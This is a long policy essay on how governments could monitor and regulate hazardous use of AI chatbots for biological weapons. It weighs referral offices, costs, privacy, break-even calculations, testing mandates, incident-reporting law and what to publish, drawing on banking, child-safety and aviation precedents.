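The volume of reports has overwhelmed the police. For *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024) interviewed 66 people at online platforms, NCMEC, police forces and campaign groups. Officers said they could not tell which reports to investigate first. For example, two reports may each concern a user who posted a single old image, but one of those users may also be abusing a child. Officers also lost time on illegal images that people had shared as jokes, and sometimes investigated the same offender twice because nobody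 had linked reports from different platforms. Many interviewees believed the police were missing chances to rescue children.

The same interviewees were glad that the CyberTipline exists because it leads to rescues and arrests. Some of its faults can be corrected easily. NCMEC tells companies when their reports are consistently poor, and Amazon's AI services and two other companies improved theirs significantly in early 2026.

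A biosecurity office would receive fewer reports than one that handles child sexual abuse images. OpenAI made only about 200 referrals on all subjects in a quarter, which a small team could handle. But each report would be harder to judge, because a question about a virus is usually lawful and seldom reveals intent, whereas abuse images are illegal in themselves and software can recognise known ones.

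That number could grow quickly if a law created the wrong incentives. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025, and a bank risks far more by failing to report a criminal than by reporting a harmless customer. A law that punished AI companies only for missed cases would encourage them to report everyone. Regulators could avoid this by inspecting a sample of decisions and accepting a company's choice to close a case if the company had recorded good reasons.

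### What monitoring would cost

FinCEN's budget was about $190 million in fiscal year 2024, and Britain's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year in 2025. An office that handled several hundred biological cases a year could be much smaller than either. As a rough guess, fifty specialists at $300,000 each, including support staff and office space, would cost $15 million, and secure systems and independent testing might double that to $30 million.

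In banking, companies pay far more for monitoring than the government does. Participants in the Bank Policy Institute's survey employed over 14,000 people and spent about $2.4 billion on compliance, more than ten times FinCEN's budget. The share of this that comes from writing reports is disputed. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) estimated in a letter that each suspicious activity report takes 21.41 hours, based on answers from 15 large banks. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*.

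AI companies could afford even the higher figure. If they made 800 referrals a year at 21.41 hours each, they would need about nine full-time employees. Reviewing all the flags that never become referrals would cost much more, but the large companies already do that for their own reasons. Smaller companies would find it harder. In a GAO review of 11 banks, compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. A law could exempt small AI companies, but attackers would then know which companies to use. Stein and colleagues add that industry-funded monitoring can be poor unless companies have a reason to do it well, which is an argument for publicly funded independent checks.

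Privacy suffers most when access spreads beyond the officials who first needed it. The Treasury inspector general's *Audit of FinCEN's Management of BSA Data* (2026) found that by 2019 FinCEN had given 11 agencies complete copies of its data. Those agencies had let about 35,000 people use them. FinCEN had not recorded why it began to offer copies, and never checked whether the agencies still needed them. It accepted the auditors' recommendations and said it would reassess each agency's access every five years. A biosecurity office could refuse to hand out copies, require a case number for every search, and delete closed cases after a fixed period.

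A central store of sensitive records may also leak. In 2021 a FinCEN official was sentenced to six months in prison for giving confidential bank reports to a journalist. Leaked records of hazardous model use could also help an attacker, because they would include answers that got past companies' filters. The office could reduce this risk by holding only summaries and leaving the full conversations with the companies.

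The anthrax investigation shows how suspicion can harm an innocent person. Steven Hatfill had worked at the same institute as Ivins, knew how such an attack might work, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax. In August 2002 the attorney general publicly named him as a person of interest. The Department of Justice later excluded him because he had never had access to the batch of anthrax in the letters. ABC News' *DOJ Settles Hatfill Suit for $5.8 Million* (2008) reported that the department paid him almost $6 million. The evidence against Hatfill was circumstantial but looked strong, and chatbot records would provide much more such evidence about many more scientists.

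A false report can harm people even if they never become widely known as suspects. In 2021 Google reported a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account. Even an accurate filter flags mostly harmless people, so a monitoring law should forbid officials to name suspects before they are charged, and should let users appeal bans and claim compensation for serious mistakes.

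Monitoring may also deter researchers from asking useful questions. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell significantly after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Most of those readers were surely harmless. No comparable study of biologists and chatbots seems to exist. The virologists whom Walsh and Gronvall interviewed in 2024 valued AI for writing code, analysing large datasets and helping scientists who are not native English speakers. A few thought that researchers on certain pathogens should expect no privacy. Most of those invited never replied, so these views may not be typical. Trusted access programmes and clear public rules on what leads to a referral would let researchers work with less anxiety.

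The most serious political risk is that a government turns the system on its critics. A court opinion released in 2023 revealed that FBI staff had improperly searched a foreign intelligence database for people arrested during the protests of 2020, and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raise a similar concern about banks' reports. They allege that the FBI and FinCEN directed banks to carry out dragnet searches that swept up customers who had done nothing suspicious, and they ask GAO to investigate this unproven allegation. They also point out that no court reviews these directives and that banks may never tell the affected customers.

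A biosecurity law could limit the use of reports to biological threats, require a judge's approval for broad searches, and pay for independent audits. Such rules help only if governments obey them. The FBI's searches broke existing rules, although the public learned of the searches because of those rules.

### A break-even calculation

Monitoring pays for itself in a simple financial sense when

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*.

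The benefits of monitoring exceed its costs when *psL* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of an attack in a given year, *s* is the share of attacks that monitoring prevents, *L* is the loss from one attack and *C* is the yearly cost of monitoring. Dividing both sides by *pL* shows that the share prevented must exceed *C*/(*pL*).

If monitoring costs $200 million a year, slightly more than FinCEN's budget, and an attack would cause a loss of $1 trillion, the share of attacks that monitoring must prevent to break even depends on how likely an attack is. If the probability is 0.1% a year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year, and monitoring must prevent 20% of attacks. If the probability is 1% a year, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, and monitoring must prevent only 2%.

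| Share of attacks that a $200 million system must prevent | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $1 trillion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yearly probability 0.01% | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | 20% |
| Yearly probability 0.1% | Cannot pay | 20% | 2% |
| Yearly probability 1% | 20% | 2% | 0.2% |

The cost is the only input that anyone can estimate reasonably well. The loss could be far above or below $1 trillion. American agencies value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so $1 trillion corresponds to fewer than 100,000 deaths. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, while the anthrax letters did a tiny fraction of that damage.

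No terrorist has ever caused a trillion-dollar loss with a biological weapon, but we can infer little from this about the annual probability of such an attack. Fifty years without one would occur 61% of the time if the annual probability were 1% (0.99⁵⁰), and 95% of the time if it were 0.1%. AI may also be changing the probability.

The share of attacks prevented is also a guess, but splitting it into steps makes it easier to criticise. Suppose 40% of attackers use a monitored model, companies detect and refer half of those, and the police stop half of the people referred. Suppose the police would have missed 80% of the people they stop without a report. Monitoring then prevents 8% of attacks (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). If monitoring costs $200 million a year and an attack would cause a loss of $1 trillion, its benefits exceed its costs when the yearly probability of an attack is above 0.25%,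 or one attack in 400 years. If only 10% of attackers used a monitored model, monitoring would prevent 2% of attacks and the threshold would rise to 1%.

A single value for *s* also hides the fact that, in past cases, the easiest attackers to catch were the least dangerous. Suppose that in any year there is a 5% chance of a small attack costing $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If monitoring prevents 30% of the small attacks and 4% of the catastrophes, it saves an average of $15 million a year from small attacks and $40 million from catastrophes. The total of $55 million would not justify spending $200 million a year on the system, even though police could point to several small plots they had stopped.

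The formula leaves out most costs that don't appear in a budget. If two million people who use models for biology each lost two hours a year to refusals and checks, at $50 an hour, this would add $200 million and double the share of attacks that monitoring must prevent to justify its cost. The formula also omits the harm to a wrongly accused scientist or a protester who stays silent, and assigning a dollar value to such harm would not settle whether a government may impose it.

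It also omits some benefits, such as better safeguards and faster investigations after an attack, and doesn't compare monitoring with other uses of the money. A government could spend the same $200 million on synthesis screening or vaccines, so monitoring should prevent more harm than those would, which is a harder test than breaking even.

### Comparing the three designs

Aggregate statistics are the cheapest design. If they cost $5 million a year and a trillion-dollar attack has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, they would need to prevent only 0.5% of such attacks to cover their cost. Companies already hold most of the figures and, with care, can publish them without exposing anyone. Officials can use them to notice when a growing share of conversations gets past the filters and to press companies to fix the problem. Stein and colleagues note that usage figures can be commercially sensitive,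 but this matters little if the recipients keep them confidential. A more serious objection is that officials cannot use totals to stop a plot or link one person's accounts. Ministers who regularly see reassuring figures may also stop asking what the figures leave out.

Reports of serious cases cost more but can do both. An office with a budget of $30 million, plus perhaps $20 million in extra work for companies, would have to prevent 5% of attacks at the same probability to justify its cost. The earlier guess of 8% would be enough. This design also exposes very few people, and it gives the police cases that a specialist has already examined. Its weakness is that the government depends on the companies' judgement. A company may overlook a dangerous user, or keep quiet to avoid embarrassment. If the law punishes silence too heavily, companies could send more reports than anyone can investigate,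 as happens with the CyberTipline.

The best argument for direct access is that the government would no longer depend on companies. Officials could search for patterns that no single company can see and check users against classified intelligence. They could also discover that a company was hiding its failures. If terrorists had already used chatbots to prepare several attacks and companies had missed them all, many people would find this argument convincing.

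On present evidence, the extra benefit of direct access over case reports is unlikely to justify the extra cost. Suppose direct access costs $500 million a year, which is $450 million more than case reports. If the yearly probability of an attack is 0.1%, direct access would have to prevent an additional 45% of attacks to justify the extra spending. That is impossible if only 40% of attackers use a monitored model, and some of those would stop using it once they knew that officials were reading. If the probability is 1%, it would have to prevent an additional 4.5%, which is conceivable. But everyone who uses a chatbot would lose privacy, and the history of FinCEN's data suggests that access would spread.

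Officials could gain some of the benefits of direct access without being given the data, as they do in banking. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, investigators who have credible evidence against someone can ask FinCEN to send that person's name to banks, which search their own records and reply if they find a match. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN handled 1,065 such requests, 58 of them related to terrorism. All the requests together covered 6,883 people and produced 64,259 matches at about 13,900 institutions.

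AI companies could answer requests like those that banks receive under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, but about people whom the police already suspect of planning a biological attack. This would help investigators link a suspect's accounts, and nobody else's conversations would leave the company. Congress would probably have to authorise it, and each request would reveal a suspect's name to several companies. The system would also need firm limits on what officials may ask for. Senator Wyden's office has asked GAO to find out whether agencies have used informal directives to banks to get around section 314(a)'s requirement to identify particular suspects.

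## How can the findings inform regulation?

When police stop a dangerous user, the weakness that person exploited remains. If several companies report that their filters miss the same kind of request, or that they cannot tell who is behind a reseller's account, officials can write a rule to make that weakness harder for others to exploit.

People can draw very different rules from the same finding. After Anthropic described its five cases in September 2026, Andrew Weber wanted to keep hostile states' researchers away from the strongest models. Representative Greg Casar, who was pushing for a ban on superintelligent AI, objected that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", according to the news site Common Dreams. A ban on superintelligence alone would not have stopped any of the five scientists, because they used ordinary commercial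 models.

Governments can decide in advance which findings would lead to which rules. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) presents an "if-then" framework that matches thresholds of hazardous capability in biological design tools to policy responses. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) also calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. The same approach could work for findings about how people use language models.

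### Matching rules to findings

Officials need stronger evidence for a rule that costs more. Suppose a rule would cost *C* a year and, if the problem is real, prevent harm worth *B* a year. Officials should adopt it if they think the probability that the problem is real exceeds *C*/*B*. If *B* is $100 million, they should adopt a $10 million rule if that probability is above 10%, but an $80 million rule only if it is above 80%. Officials can also accept weaker evidence for a rule they could easily reverse.

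If novices are getting usable answers about biological weapons, the obvious response is a minimum standard for safeguards. One accurate answer is enough reason to make a company fix its model, but before setting an industry-wide standard, officials should see the same failure in several companies' models and hear from experts that the answers would help a beginner more than an internet search would. They could then require every model to refuse at least 90% of a confidential set of high-risk questions and answer at least 95% of a harmless set. The second requirement would prevent companies from complying by refusing all biology questions. The test would need many questions because chance affects the score. With 200 high-risk questions, a model with a true refusal rate of 90% will usually score between 86% and 94%, so a score of 88% would not prove a violation, but a score of 66%, which GPT-5.6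 Sol got in SecureBio's test, would.

Trained users with unclear aims are harder to regulate, because a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop their colleagues. A company can use a trusted access programme to give dual-use help only to verified users. The trade news site Forkast describes Anthropic's version, which restricts dangerous biology questions, allows harmless ones and limits those in between to approved users. A government could make this a policy by setting the checks itself and having every large company accept the same certificate, so that a virologist would apply only once.

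Compulsory identity checks need stronger evidence than a minimum safeguard does, because they would burden thousands of legitimate scientists. Anthropic's five cases are not enough, since the company could not determine what the research was for and, as Volz reports, erred on the side of caution. Officials would want trials showing that the models substantially help trained scientists with the restricted work. They would also want to know whether the checks would have distinguished past credible cases from ordinary research. Bruce Ivins would have passed an employment check, and Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can bypass verification and monitoring.

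Identity checks could also shut out people who mean no harm. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* predicts that AI will increase the number of "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories that work with dangerous materials at the margins of the usual safety rules. Their intent is benign or ambiguous, and the main danger may be an accident. GovAI therefore recommends stronger biosafety, meaning the prevention of accidents and other unintended harm. A trusted access programme could follow this advice by asking about a laboratory's training and equipment, which an inspector can verify, unlike intent.

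Hidden resellers are a reason to require customer verification. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that, besides the covert platform for virologists, Anthropic found a researcher who reached Claude through American virtual infrastructure with an automatically generated account. A rule could require anyone who resells access to a powerful model to identify customers and keep records of who sent what. A few well-documented cases would justify this, because officials only need to show that companies don't know who their users are, not that any of those users is dangerous. Determined people will still use false identities, so the rule would mostly make hiding slower and more expensive.

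If dangerous users move to open-weight models, rules for AI companies will no longer affect them, and developers' own precautions may not last. The developers of Evo 2, an open model that generates genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but Chan and colleagues cite researchers who later restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. Controls on physical materials still work, because someone with a private model may need to buy DNA or equipment. These controls also require the least evidence about language models, since screening DNA orders would be worthwhile even if nobody had ever misused a chatbot. Officials can seldom observe users moving to private models, so reports from police and DNA suppliers would mainly help officials decide which materials to control and how strictly.

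A long period without credible cases is a reason to relax rules only if companies would have detected any that occurred. If cases occur at random and companies detect an average of three in a given period, there is a 5% chance that they detect none (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Two years without a detected case therefore suggests an average of no more than about 1.5 detected cases a year. If companies detect only half of all cases, the true average could still be three a year. Officials should also send test requests to confirm that detection works, and look for signs that users have moved elsewhere.

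If monitoring finds little hazardous use, the restrictions themselves might be the reason. Officials could test this by relaxing one restriction at a time while continuing to collect the same figures. Anthropic did something similar in August 2026, when it let Fable 5 answer far more biology questions but continued to divert those about virology and toxicology. A law could make this routine by giving each restriction an expiry date, so officials would need new evidence to keep it.

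### Two US policies that findings could improve

Two 2026 White House policies already regulate some of the relevant research and materials. One of them, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026), prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and for certain research with foreign partners. A government board reviews proposals that might involve such gain-of-function research, and lead researchers must continuously assess their own work, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

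The July policy covers AI only in part. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy applies when researchers plan to create or modify an agent that meets the definition, even if the idea came from computer work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including the development of models, unless an "entity of concern" such as a hostile country takes part. An American scientist could therefore ask a chatbot to help design a dangerous change to a virus without breaking the policy, as long as nobody planned to make the virus.

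Findings about model use could help officials judge whether this exemption is safe. If credible cases showed scientists repeatedly taking dangerous designs into the laboratory, officials would have a reason to review the computer work earlier. Many conversations about such designs would not be reason enough, because most may never lead to laboratory work. The findings could also inform a working group that is exploring rules for privately funded research, which the funding ban does not cover.

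In one of Anthropic's cases, the written results of the research on the mosquito-borne virus described changes as losses of function, although the original application had proposed gains. A policy that relies on researchers to classify their own work could miss this kind of discrepancy, so the review board could ask an outside virologist to check a sample of the classifications.

Microbiologists have reason to insist on good evidence before the government extends the ban. The American Society for Microbiology says the categories are so broad that the policy will hinder the country's response to infectious diseases. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that detects, prevents and treats illness.

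The November policy on synthesis screening is more detailed. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must verify customers, check orders above a minimum length with software NIST has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines that print DNA in a laboratory must block jobs the software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

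The policy's largest gap is that it covers only people and organisations that take federal research money. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes American specialists' reactions. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder, and hoped that suppliers would extend the checks to all customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in laboratories, and that people can alter DNA without ordering it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that NIST would receive enough money for its new duties.

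Police findings would be especially useful for closing this gap. If officers discovered that people referred by AI companies had bought DNA from suppliers outside the policy, Congress would have direct evidence that the rules should cover the whole market. Two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, address this issue, and NTI wants Congress to combine the best parts of each. It also wants the Commerce Department to review the rules every two years, while the current policy requires a review only every four. AI can change a lot even in two years, so the department should be able to act on urgent findings between reviews.

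The history of synthesis screening shows how slowly a finding can become a rule. In 2002, scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the screening that followed as a series of reactive steps, beginning with software that companies used voluntarily. The United States took 24 years from the poliovirus demonstration to issue a policy with independent verification and penalties, and privately funded buyers are still exempt.

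### No federal duty to test models

Neither policy requires anyone to test a language model. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing its five cases but complained that these efforts were voluntary. Gounder quotes him as saying that developers of frontier and biological models face no federal requirement to have those models checked for serious weaknesses or national security risks.

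Inglesby is right about federal policy. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Carvao (2026) describes those with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory testing and calls CAISI's $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically. Britain's AI Security Institute has several times as much. State laws fill part of the gap by making large developers follow their own published safety frameworks, but they apply only to very large general-purpose models, and specialised biological models usually need far less computing power. In testimony to Congress, Pannu (2025) recommended giving CAISI authority to define the narrow subset of biological models that pose risks to society, so that regulation would not burden the rest.

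Anthropic proposed its own rules in June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, they would require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. The risks include biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control of AI, and AI that automates research and development. The proposal also covers how society can prepare for biological and cyber threats. The requirements for developers would address much of Inglesby's complaint about frontier models, but they might not cover a small laboratory with a specialised biological model.

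Findings about how people use the models, which compulsory tests would not provide, could help officials choose what to test. Officials should not choose tests only by what users ask about most, because most of the alarming requests that OpenAI found in 2025 concerned poisons, which seldom threaten more than a few people at a time. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to start with the worst outcomes, above all pandemics, then identify the capabilities that could lead to them and design tests for those capabilities. Findings about use are more helpful for identifying capabilities than for ranking outcomes, because they can reveal a kind of help that the testers had not considered.

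### Is the evidence strong enough for rules?

Some researchers have argued that governments were making rules on a weak scientific basis. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) examined whether the published studies were based on a precise account of how AI could lead to an attack and tested that account properly. They found the field immature and often speculative, and concluded that the language models and biological tools of the time posed no immediate risk.

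Their main objection was that information is only one part of an attack. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and no study they knew of had connected a chatbot's answers to those later steps. They also criticised rules based on how much computing power a developer uses, because a smaller model can match a larger one. A developer could also avoid a special threshold for models trained mainly on biological data by changing the proportion of such data.

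Peppin and colleagues considered the danger worth studying. They wanted research to cover every step toward an attack, focus on models made or trained for biology, and compare AI with tools people already have. They thought policymakers should support better tests instead of requiring unsound ones.

*The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, argued from the early studies that a ban on open-source language models, which some experts had proposed in 2023, would have stifled innovation without addressing the main biosecurity concerns. A ban on those early models does look excessive in hindsight. But ITIF treated the failure of small studies to find a significant effect as agreement that there was none, and newer models soon made those results out of date. By April 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching its high-risk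 level, as *How to solve AI biosecurity* points out.

Studies since 2024 have met some of the demands for better tests. Anthropic's planning trials included the comparison with the internet that Peppin and colleagues wanted, and the 153-person laboratory trial tested physical work instead of written answers. Chan and colleagues conclude from the laboratory trial and other studies that AI helps mainly with digital tasks, while practical skill remains a substantial barrier. They also cite an analysis according to which this barrier is overstated.

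There is less evidence about trained scientists. On a test of specialised problems in virology laboratories, the best model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists answering in their own fields got 22.1%. This suggests that a model can give experts information they don't already have. But the test did not measure whether correct answers help scientists make a failed experiment work, and nobody has followed scientists with and without AI through a complete project.

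The evidence supports compulsory testing and reporting now, along with minimum safeguards for the strongest models. It does not yet support a ban on openly available models or strict licensing for every biologist. Requiring proof before making any rule could prevent governments from getting that proof, because much of the missing evidence is in companies' records and a government may need a rule to obtain it.

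In *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, the pseudonymous commentator Cremieux argues that regulation should be guided by data, not imagined catastrophes, and that Chinese models would limit the effect of any such rules to a delay of less than a year. The first point is a good argument for monitoring, but the second is less persuasive as an argument against rules, since a delay of several months could give DNA suppliers and health agencies time to prepare. Still, officials should count only those months as the benefit when they weigh the rules against the burden on researchers.

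### When the regulated companies supply the evidence

Companies choose what their filters look for, which accounts to investigate and which cases to publish. A company that fears regulation may search less thoroughly or report less, while one that wants regulation may emphasise dangers that its competitors handle badly. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to its own advantage, among the risks for policy on synthetic DNA.

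For example, zero data retention hid what the virologists on the covert platform were asking. A law could address this weakness by requiring every company to keep records, as Anthropic already does for its most capable models. It would also remove the commercial disadvantage that Anthropic expected from its own rule. Before choosing, officials should ask OpenAI, which is developing an alternative, for evidence on whether its approach would address the same weakness.

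Companies with a stake in a regulation can still be right about it. AI companies joined scientists and other experts in an open letter calling for compulsory DNA screening, which would cost other businesses more than it would cost the AI companies. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also lists national security experts and former White House officials among the signatories. Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed laws covering the whole market, though they too have an interest, because competitors that skip screening can charge less. A proposal deserves more confidence when people with different interests support it, and the most when a company provides evidence against its own interests.

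Independent checks can reduce the bias further. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* notes that companies often decide what outside testers may examine and need not act on the results. It recommends independent biological tests for any model the federal government buys or uses. Harvard's Belfer Center proposes that the government license private auditors to enforce safeguards. Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the company they audit selects and pays them, so a regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a fee on the whole industry.

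Auditors should also examine how a company selected its cases. They could read a random sample of the flags it dismissed and check whether it investigated users in permitted countries as carefully as those in restricted ones. Independence also requires several testers. Of the four studies of language models that Peppin and colleagues compared, three involved the same contractor, so a flaw in its methods could have affected most of the evidence.

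### Reports that governments may not use to regulate

Companies report more freely if nobody can use their reports against them, but regulators need those reports to learn which rules are necessary. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, strongly favours the companies. No federal, state or local government could use information from a report "to regulate, or to bring an enforcement action against" the developer that submitted it. Courts could not admit the report as evidence against the developer either.

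The bill makes three exceptions. Federal agencies could use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Officials could use it to enforce the reporting duty, for example against a developer that reported late. A developer could still be liable for the underlying incident if someone established the facts independently of the report.

It is unclear whether the bar would apply to a general rule. Suppose a developer reports that its filter missed a type of hazardous request, and Commerce, acting under some other law, then requires every developer to block such requests. The developer that reported the problem could challenge the rule because the rule regulates it too. Commerce would reply that the rule prevents a risk to public safety, which the first exception allows. If courts accepted that reply, the exception could cover nearly every safety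 rule, and the bar would have little effect. If they rejected it, reporting a problem honestly could make that problem harder to regulate.

State governments, such as California's, could not use the public safety exception to justify a rule based on one of these reports. The bar applies to them, but the exception covers only Commerce and "any other agency", and the bill defines agencies as federal bodies only. Congress would have more freedom, because it can always pass a new law that overrides an old one.

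Aviation handles the conflict differently, by keeping reporting separate from enforcement. In December 1974, a misunderstanding led an airliner to hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then created a confidential reporting programme. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could punish them.

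NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes, which the programme excludes. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation in another way. The FAA may still use the reports to change procedures and write rules for everyone.

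Parts of this system would be hard to copy for AI. Pilots report voluntarily, and protection is the main reason they take part, whereas Moran's bill would require companies to report and fine those that didn't. The bill could therefore work with less protection, but some would still help, because companies have many ways to avoid discovering problems they would have to report. Anonymity would also be weaker, because there are only a few leading AI developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a competitor might recognise a company from the description of its filter.

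Congress could resolve most of the conflict by removing the words "to regulate" from the bar and stating that agencies may use reports to write rules for all developers. The bar on using a report to punish its author would remain. SecureBio suggests protecting developers from liability if they submit their models for testing and address the risks that the testers find. A similar condition in Moran's bill would deny protection to a company that reported the same broken filter every quarter without repairing it.

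Regulators can also rely less on protected reports. If a developer reports a weakness, CAISI could test for it in every large company's model and publish the general result. A new rule would then be based mainly on the government's own tests, which any company could challenge on their merits. This would take longer than acting on the report directly, so agencies would still need the public safety exception when someone was already exploiting a weakness.

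## What should the public be told?

If companies report confidentially to a government office, and officials test filters in private, the public will see almost nothing of the system. Officials would have to decide how much they can publish without helping an attacker, harming innocent people or causing needless fear.

### Reasons to publish

The main reason to tell the public about monitoring is accountability. A monitoring office could fail by missing dangerous people or by keeping files on harmless ones, and it could easily hide both failures. If it published each year how many people companies referred, how many the police investigated and how many investigations found nothing, legislators could see whether the system had grown tenfold or had never found anyone dangerous.

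Publishing findings can also build support for proportionate measures. Biologists will more readily accept having to prove their identity before using a chatbot if they know what kind of misuse the check is meant to stop. People who hear only about the most frightening cases may demand a ban where a minimum standard would be enough.

Laboratories and suppliers may notice things that an AI company can't. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* describes Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist who worked for al-Qaeda in 1999. In letters to the group, he claimed to have visited a high-containment laboratory, apparently in Britain, while trying to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. A warning that terrorists were recruiting scientists with real credentials could have helped staff recognise such a visitor. Ordinary readers can help too. In 1995 the *Washington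 Post* printed the manifesto of the Unabomber, who had been sending bombs to Americans since 1978, and his brother recognised the ideas and the wording.

Officials also need to correct rumours, including those they start themselves. In January 2003 a field test in a London flat wrongly indicated ricin. Within two days, more precise tests found none, but an employee of the government laboratory told the police that the laboratory had found traces. Two years later, a United Nations group was still telling the Security Council that a group in Britain linked to al-Qaeda had come close to an attack.

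### What publication can damage

An information hazard is true information whose spread could help someone cause harm, such as a chatbot conversation that got past a filter. Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that the danger depends on who might misuse the information. The few sophisticated attackers probably know the easy facts already, so publishing those facts adds little risk from them, but even an easy fact may help the many unsophisticated attackers who could not have found it alone. Since the people who ask chatbots openly about poisons are mostly novices, officials should be careful about publishing even details that any virologist would find trivial.

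Secrecy can also do harm. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin worked against it. Withholding it limited the number of groups that could develop a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacterium and tested the toxin, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins, so wider sharing might have ended the alarm sooner.

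Publication can also draw attackers' attention to biology. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, the study in which novices with chatbots outscored experts, acknowledges that its findings carry this risk. The researchers published because they thought hiding the evidence would hinder safeguards. That was reasonable, since newspapers had already reported that chatbots might help with biological weapons. Naming the model that refuses least is riskier, because an attacker could switch to it the same day.

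Harm to people named without proof is the easiest danger to prevent, but leaving out names may not be enough. Few military institutes in any country study a particular virus, so a description that gives the country, the virus and the type of institute could identify the scientists to their colleagues. Steven Hatfill lost his job after officials publicly linked him to the 2001 anthrax attacks, and he was later cleared.

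Needless fear also causes practical problems. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American police and laboratories had to deal with thousands of hoaxes and false alarms while looking for the real letters.

### Did Western warnings give al-Qaeda the idea?

Lewis and colleagues write that American concern over bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. The main evidence is a message that Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, sent to its military chief, Muhammad Atif, on 15 April 1999. Zawahiri wrote that his side had noticed such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". In his account, the enemy had done this by warning again and again that the weapons were simple to make from common materials.

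The message is probably genuine. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul in 2001 from a seller who claimed they were stolen from Atif's office. The seller's word is weak evidence, but the files support it. In *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details*, Cullison and Higgins describe a letter requesting an interview with Ahmed Shah Massoud, an Afghan enemy of al-Qaeda, for a journalist called Karim Touzani. According to the computer's internal record, someone spent 97 minutes typing it in May 2001. On 9 September, two men posing as journalists, one with a passport in Touzani's name, detonated a bomb while interviewing Massoud. A forger might have learned the name from the news, but would also have had to fake the computer's record and years of other files.

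It is less clear which warnings Zawahiri meant. The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests that one may have come from William Cohen, the US defense secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly found in Afghanistan. But Zawahiri mentioned repeated warnings, and this was a single broadcast.

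George Tenet, a former CIA director, thought that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack in Tokyo. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. Osama bin Laden left Sudan in 1996, so the payment was probably made before Cohen's broadcast.

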